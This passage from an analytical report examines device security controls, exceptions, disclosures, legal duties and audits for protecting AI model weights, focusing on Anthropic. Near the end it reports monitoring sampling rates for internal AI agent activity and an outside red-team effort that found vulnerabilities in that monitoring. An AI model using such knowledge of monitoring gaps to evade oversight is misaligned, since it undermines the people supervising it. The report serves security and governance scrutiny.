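| Scope | The minimum macOS version, on one laptop |
| Reason | The measuring tool fails on the new version |
| Compensating control | The laptop can't reach the weights, and EDR alerts from it get priority |
| End date | April 30 |

A compensating control is a different safeguard that makes up for some of the lost protection. Here the engineer keeps the old system but temporarily gives up the laptop's most sensitive access.

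1. The engineer makes the request before the deadline and explains what fails.
2. A reviewer first looks for a way to avoid the exception. If the tool can run on a separate machine, the laptop can be updated on time.
3. If it can't, someone other than the engineer approves the exception. An administrator applies it to that laptop only and checks that the compensating control works.
4. The engineer gets a reminder two weeks before the end date. If the fix has arrived, they update the laptop and close the exception early.
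5. On April 30 the exception ends automatically. An extension requires a new request with a current reason.

At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to model weights has to give a justification, get a second person's approval, and accept a permission that expires automatically. During Google's migration, Peck and colleagues allowed temporary openings in the new network only for services that had a concrete plan to stop needing them. That condition is useful for any exception, because an exception with an end date but no such plan usually gets extended.

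Google's way of withdrawing VPN access shows how to end a permission that people have forgotten about. *BeyondCorp 5* describes a system that found employees who had gone 45 days without using any service that needed the VPN. It warned them by email 30 days before their access would expire, and again seven days before. Employees could keep their access by using such a service, so they didn't have to argue that they might need it someday.

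Exceptions accumulate if they have no end dates. If a company with 2,000 laptops grants ten exceptions a month, each for a different laptop, and closes none, it will have 120 after a year and coverage will be down to 94 percent. If it grants them at the same rate but each expires after two months, about 20 will be open at any time and coverage will stay near 99 percent.

Anthropic's 2025 account of its security measures included plans to reduce exceptions and bypasses and to better track whether staff resolved exceptions on time. It didn't include the number of exceptions or how long they usually lasted.

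### Whether refusals drive people to unapproved tools

Strict enforcement improves coverage, since every exception is a place where an attack might succeed. But refusing a request can also create a gap that no dashboard shows. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* that refusing AI agents leads employees to adopt them secretly, leaving the security team with no record of what the agents do and usually no way to switch them off. He attributes most of this to approved routes that are too slow. Praetorian similarly worried that allowlisting would lead employees to move their work to personal devices.

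Strict rules leave employees few ways to move company information outside approved systems, because unapproved programs won't start on a locked-down laptop and the gateway blocks personal computers. This is a good argument for strict rules on model weights and most source code, but a much weaker one for research ideas, which an employee can retype into a chatbot on a home PC. The rules also can't recover information that has already left, and the company may never learn that it did.

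Another argument for strict enforcement is that exceptions lead to more exceptions. Once one team has a way around a rule, others will ask for it, and the most influential people will often get it first. But a company can meet a legitimate need without lifting the rule. It can supply a separate development machine, approve one version of a tool, or permit an agent to draft emails but not send them.

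Clinton suggests looking for the conditions under which the company would approve a use, starting with a small group, watching the records and then expanding. He expects approval without controls to cause incidents. His argument needs some caution because Anthropic sells AI agents, the article gives no figures for how often refusals lead to secret use, and he was writing about agents, not about every blocked program.

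The mechanism is still believable, and it suggests that the company should refuse unknown software on laptops that can reach the weights but give researchers somewhere else to run it from their first day. For everyone else, a quick decision on a request probably matters more than a permissive one, because an employee who expects an answer within the hour has less reason to look for a way around the rule.

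### The staff cost of Anthropic's 2026 hardening

Security also takes people away from other work. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent the company had expected to need. The hardening effort that began in April 2026 required far more people. Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

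At 40 hours each, 150 engineers work 6,000 hours a week, about 36 times the weekly loss in the 2,000-employee example. Anthropic didn't publish how long each person stayed on the effort or how much it delayed the company's products, so outsiders can't work out the total.

Device controls can account for only part of this disruption. The changes that Anthropic listed mostly concerned its computing clusters, internal services and accounts with standing access, and included retiring old infrastructure and isolating running programs better. A company that wants to put its laptops into lockdown shouldn't expect to have to stop building products to do so. Anthropic's experience is better evidence of how disruptive it is to strengthen many defences at once, after the use of AI agents has outgrown them.

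## What AI companies, standards and laws say about these controls

Anthropic has disclosed both of the main device controls, in public descriptions dating back to October 2024. These descriptions name the controls clearly but give little detail on how many devices and systems each one covers.

### Anthropic's disclosures from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of increasingly capable models. Alongside the revision, it described the security it planned for those models. It would enforce "binary authorization on every endpoint", meaning every employee's computer or phone, and require strict approval for any software that needed local installation. A device that missed critical updates would have restricted access until it was patched, much as Google moves a laptop to a lower trust tier. Anthropic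 called these descriptions non-binding and said many of the measures were already in place, but did not identify which.

When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls as in place rather than planned. They included binary allowlisting, context-aware access, managed laptop configurations, device health monitoring and device authorization. Anthropic gave each of these except allowlisting only a few words in a list. It didn't say which systems checked a laptop's condition or what happened to a laptop that failed.

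Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is more exact and says that only explicitly approved, Anthropic-managed devices could authenticate to systems containing model weights. This is a strong rule, but it leaves out systems without weights. These usually include systems for research documents, chat and most source code, and might include a system that issues credentials for the weights. Anthropic may well require managed devices for these systems too, since its 2025 account mentioned context-aware access without limiting it to systems containing weights, but the 2026 statement doesn't cover them.

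Anthropic also made stronger claims about allowlisting over time. In 2025 it credited allowlisting and EDR with blocking less sophisticated malware. In February 2026 it wrote that only pre-approved software could run on employee devices, and that this could block malware "regardless of how it arrives on the system". This claim is too optimistic about malicious scripts, which can run inside an approved program such as Python. Anthropic also doesn't explain in the 2026 entry how it treats programs that its researchers have just compiled.

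Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web. The ten security controls that ai.rud.is lists from the report are the same as in February.

| Date | Status | Device rule | Software rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Plan, partly in place | Devices that miss critical updates have restricted access | Only approved software on every endpoint |
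| May 2025 | In place | Device authorization, health monitoring and context-aware access, with no systems specified | Binary allowlisting |
| February 2026 | In place | Only approved managed devices can sign in to systems containing weights | Only pre-approved software can run on employee devices |
| August 2026 | In place, with some caveats reportedly redacted | Device authorization | Binary allowlisting |

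The status of these controls in Anthropic's policy has also changed. Earlier editions defined each security standard partly through lists of required controls, which Anthropic later found "overly rigid". A list gives outsiders something definite to check, whereas a general goal leaves more to the company's judgement, though a rigid list can lead a company to keep an outdated control just to satisfy it. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put its plans for further improvement in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says that the roadmap's goals are public and that Anthropic will report whether it meets them, but that they are "no hard commitments".

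### What Anthropic redacted

In the February report, Anthropic redacted text about one of the ten controls, the rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. It also removed an appendix that came just before the section on weight security. It cited public safety for both redactions.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls by August, which would mean much more was missing than before. The report doesn't identify the six. thezvi's discussion of the same appendix focuses on which attackers are in scope and doesn't mention the caveats, so the figure depends on one commentator's reading.

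At least one of the two device controls, allowlisting and device authorization, probably has a caveat. If Anthropic's six controls with caveats were a random selection from the ten, the chance that neither device control was among them would be 28 in 210, or about 13 percent. The selection surely wasn't random, so this is only a rough guide. A caveat might be a minor technical detail about how the control works or an exception for a whole team, and the public sentence about "only pre-approved software" would look the same in either case.

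Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, also from February 2026, gives two general reasons for redacting text: publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Technical employees could read the redacted text, as could an internal team whose job is to challenge the company's arguments. Anthropic also planned to show it to some external reviewers and to ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

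Secrecy makes sense for some caveats. Attackers who learned that one research team's laptops are exempt from allowlisting would know whom to target. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic similarly withheld weaknesses in its AI monitoring from the August report, partly to keep them out of search results and training data. But readers can't tell whether a withheld caveat would help attackers or merely embarrass the company, so they have to rely on someone who has read the original.

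The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has separate sections on redactions and external review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already done one such review. It examined the February report's section on automated research, with the help of non-public material, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It is encouraging that METR was willing to publish that verdict, but its review concerned a different subject and can't settle whether the laptop controls work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi wrote about it.

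### Which attackers the controls are meant to stop

RAND's 2024 study of model weight security provides a useful scale for such claims, with five levels defined by the attackers a company at each level should be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Largest budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | $10,000 |
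| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level cyber forces | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Each level adds to the measures of the one below, so no single control is enough to reach a level. Device controls should help most in the middle of the scale. A managed-device rule and a strict allowlist both hinder a criminal with a stolen password and ordinary malware. But an attacker with $10 million can buy or find an unknown flaw in an approved program, use it to take over a managed laptop, and satisfy both controls. The controls still limit that attacker's options, but the company needs other defences to stop the theft.

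Anthropic designed its current protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. State programs are in scope only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. The February report excludes:

- state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a new chain of attacks or a recruited employee
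- roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop attacks on previously unknown flaws
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights

This seems close to RAND's third level but short of it on insiders, although the two schemes use different definitions.

Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defines as anyone, regardless of hacking skill, who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An expert hacker in the marketing department without such access would therefore be in scope as a basic insider.

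In its stated protections, Anthropic doesn't promise to stop a researcher who decides to steal the weights. This exclusion has only a limited effect on device controls, because a managed laptop wouldn't do much to stop its legitimate user. A criminal who takes over an honest researcher's laptop still counts as an outsider, and Anthropic still aims to stop that attack.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that no frontier AI developer, including itself, can currently protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers with previously unknown exploits. Anthropic expects this to get harder because models are improving faster than defences and other ways of extracting a model's abilities are becoming more expensive for thieves.

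thezvi objects that this level of protection is too low for what Anthropic now has. The August report disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic has no plans to release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported. Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it but doesn't make its weights any harder to steal. Anthropic's own recommendation for the whole industry is stricter than its current protections. As thezvi summarizes it, the theft of weights should not significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

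### What other AI developers have promised

Other leading developers have published their own security goals in frameworks. The table uses versions from 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February), Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August). Companies revise these documents often, so the table shows what each company promised in the version listed.

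| Company | Security goal in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for "Critical" ones |
| Google DeepMind | A recommended RAND security level for each dangerous capability |
| Meta | For the riskiest models, access for only a small number of experts, and protection against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
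| Microsoft | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats for high-risk models |
| xAI | Protection of critical model information against a motivated non-state attacker |

These goals are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's is the easiest to interpret because RAND describes each level in detail. Meta's depends on what the company considers practicable. Microsoft and xAI name the attackers they aim to stop, which helps, but companies could aim to stop the same attackers with very different laptop rules.

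OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for models at the Critical level during development, not just at release. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. If a company waits until release to secure a model like this, its employees will already have worked with the weights for months. Device controls matter during that time because employees' laptops are one of the main routes to an unreleased model.

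Companies also disclose information about their device controls outside their frameworks. Google's engineers have published far more about these controls than Anthropic has, including rules, failures and support figures. However, most of their accounts are at least five years old and describe Google as a whole. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI admitted that two devices lacked its new settings. That admission is more informative than most lists of controls, but a company without such an incident may never publish anything similar.

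### The cloud providers that hold the weights

A rule for Anthropic's laptops doesn't apply to the laptops of the companies that run its servers. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, as well as directly. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI company's weights can be at most as secure as its computing providers. Its argument goes roughly like this:

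1. Anthropic's weights are on machines that another company controls, so people with enough access at that company may be able to copy them.
2. Anthropic promised to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams, and this promise includes teams at the companies that host the weights.
3. Anthropic probably can't stop a determined team that already works inside one of these companies.
4. Anthropic is therefore probably breaking its own policy.

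Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, left a note on the essay. Anthropic replied that the threat was outside the scope of its policy, and that it thought the May 2025 revision made this clear. The essay's author disagreed.

The dispute is over who counts as an insider. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access to systems that process weights, and some of a cloud provider's staff arguably have that access, which would put them out of scope. But the policy covered outside hosts separately, requiring Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security standard even in a partner's environment. It also put corporate espionage teams in scope, with no exception for those employed by a host. The definition's focus on access makes Anthropic's reading possible, but the critic's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "insider". The policy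 should have settled a question this important.

Whichever reading of the policy is right, a thief who stole the weights from a cloud provider could do as much damage as one who stole them from Anthropic. Anthropic could lock down all its own laptops and still lose the weights through an administrator's laptop at a provider. More providers give attackers more targets. If each of three providers had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of a successful theft in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 3 percent. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in the August report, which notes, according to ai.rud.is, that the number of places to attack grows as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security.

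In 2025, Anthropic wrote that outside partners had to implement security controls equivalent to its own. Its examples included multi-factor authentication, role-based access, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration testing and approval before anyone deploys a model. They didn't include managed devices or allowlisting, though the list may not have been complete. Anthropic would need the right to inspect a partner's controls to know whether they were equivalent. The April 2026 incident at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors involved a different kind of partner, and no weights were taken, but it shows why a requirement in a contract isn't enough by itself.

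Confidential computing, which RAND recommended, could reduce the need to trust the provider. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and releases the decryption key only to approved software, so a provider's administrator could control the server without being able to read the weights on it. The description "at most as secure as the provider" would be too strong for such a system, although the AI company would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved software. The provider's staff would also have physical access to the hardware, which helps an attacker with enough time and equipment.

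### What the law requires

Legal rules on securing model weights mostly require a company to reach a goal or to publish and follow its own plan. They leave the company considerable freedom to choose its device controls.

| Instrument | Force | Main security duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Decide which attackers to resist, and meet a set of security objectives |
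| California's SB 53 | Binding | Publish and follow a framework that covers how the company secures unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the EU's binding duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A company can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

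The code is more specific about devices than the Act. It lists zero trust architecture among the ways to prevent unauthorized access to a company's network. To prevent unauthorized copying of weights, it calls for access management on every device that stores them and for alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device. Signatories can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

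Signatories must also define a security goal that takes insider threats into account. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders in Anthropic's Risk Report doesn't show what the company has promised EU regulators because, according to Anthropic, it handles legal requirements that go beyond the report in separate documents.

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfer. This duty is directly relevant to internal models such as Anthropic's Model 2. Each developer chooses its own controls but must follow the framework it publishes. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is doing so, with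 penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A vague framework is therefore safer for the developer than a precise one, because "we restrict access to authorized devices" is harder to violate than "we admit only managed devices, with no exceptions".

SB 53 also lets a company redact the documents it publishes to comply with the law, in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare a published claim about a control with any caveat the company redacted. Anthropic says its Risk Reports may serve some regulatory requirements but are not designed to meet them all, so this rule may not cover them.

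The amended RAISE Act closely follows California's approach and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Incident reports could reveal more about device controls than frameworks do, because investigators usually have to determine which control failed. Security guidance such as NIST's and Australia's is voluntary for AI companies unless a law, contract or customer requires them to follow it.

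### What an audit can establish

Anthropic listed four certifications or attestations in its 2025 account: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2. All four involved audits and provide real evidence, but each covers only a fairly narrow question.

**SOC 2** is an auditor's report on whether a company's controls meet a set of criteria for security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The company describes the system and the controls that the auditor will examine. If the company includes a rule that all laptops run allowlisting, the auditor can test it. If the company promises only to protect laptops against malware, ordinary antivirus software might be enough to pass.

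**ISO 27001** certification shows that a company has a working process for finding and managing its security risks. The company sets the scope and records which standard controls it has chosen and why. **ISO 42001** applies a similar approach to managing AI systems, and **CSA STAR Level 2** adds an outside assessment of cloud security. A company could hold all three and still permit some unapproved software, as long as it had a process for deciding to.

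Auditors also rely on samples, which can miss clustered exceptions. In the earlier example, 40 of a company's 2,000 laptops were exempt, 30 of them on one team of 150 engineers. An auditor who checks 25 of the company's laptops at random has about a 60 percent chance of finding no exception, because 0.98<sup>25</sup> is about 0.60. A sample of 25 from that team would almost certainly find at least one, but a general security audit may have no reason to single out the team.

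An auditor could easily check every laptop because the management system already has a record for each one. The auditor could compare the full list of devices with the list of those enforcing the rule, then investigate the differences. This would miss laptops absent from both lists, so the auditor would also want sign-in records, which show every device that connected.

Testers can look for failures that an audit misses. Anthropic has hired outside specialists to simulate attacks, and it said that audits of its initial ASL-3 design had produced important suggestions. A tester might start with a researcher's stolen password, or with a harmless imitation of malware on a managed laptop, and try to reach a system that holds model weights. If the tester got through, that would prove a route existed. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the defences work, since another tester with more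 time might succeed, but the company would still learn more about how well the controls work together than it could from a list of them.

Anthropic did not publish the auditors' suggestions or the detailed results of these tests in its 2025 account. Full results would help attackers, but the company could disclose how many simulated attacks reached their target, how long it took to detect them, and whether it had fixed the weaknesses they used.

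### The figures that would make a claim checkable

Anthropic's disclosure about its AI monitoring is more useful because it includes the share of activity that is monitored. According to ai.rud.is, the August report gives sampling rates for different kinds of internal AI activity. Anthropic's monitors check 25 percent of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of some other tool-use traffic. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. A statement that the company "monitors internal AI use" would have been true, but readers would not have known how little of that traffic was checked.

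An outside tester from METR spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

A comparable disclosure about device controls would need only a few figures:

- the share of company devices on which allowlisting blocks unknown programs, leaving out those in monitor mode
- the same share for people who can reach weights, source code or signing keys
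- the number of open exceptions, and how long they have lasted
- the systems that accept only managed devices, at least by category
- the share of accounts and connections to those systems that the device check doesn't cover

Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company that says it uses binary allowlisting enforces it on every laptop or has exempted all of its researchers. The chances of stopping an attack on the weights would be very different in those two cases. Anthropic's 2025 plan to reduce exceptions and bypasses confirms only that some existed.

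A company could reasonably worry that publishing a low figure for one small team would attract attackers. The concern is weaker for a company-wide percentage, which doesn't identify an exposed laptop, and sophisticated attackers may learn more by probing the company than from its annual average. A company that considers even the averages too sensitive could give them to an outside reviewer with access to the device records and let the reviewer publish a judgement, as METR did for automated research.
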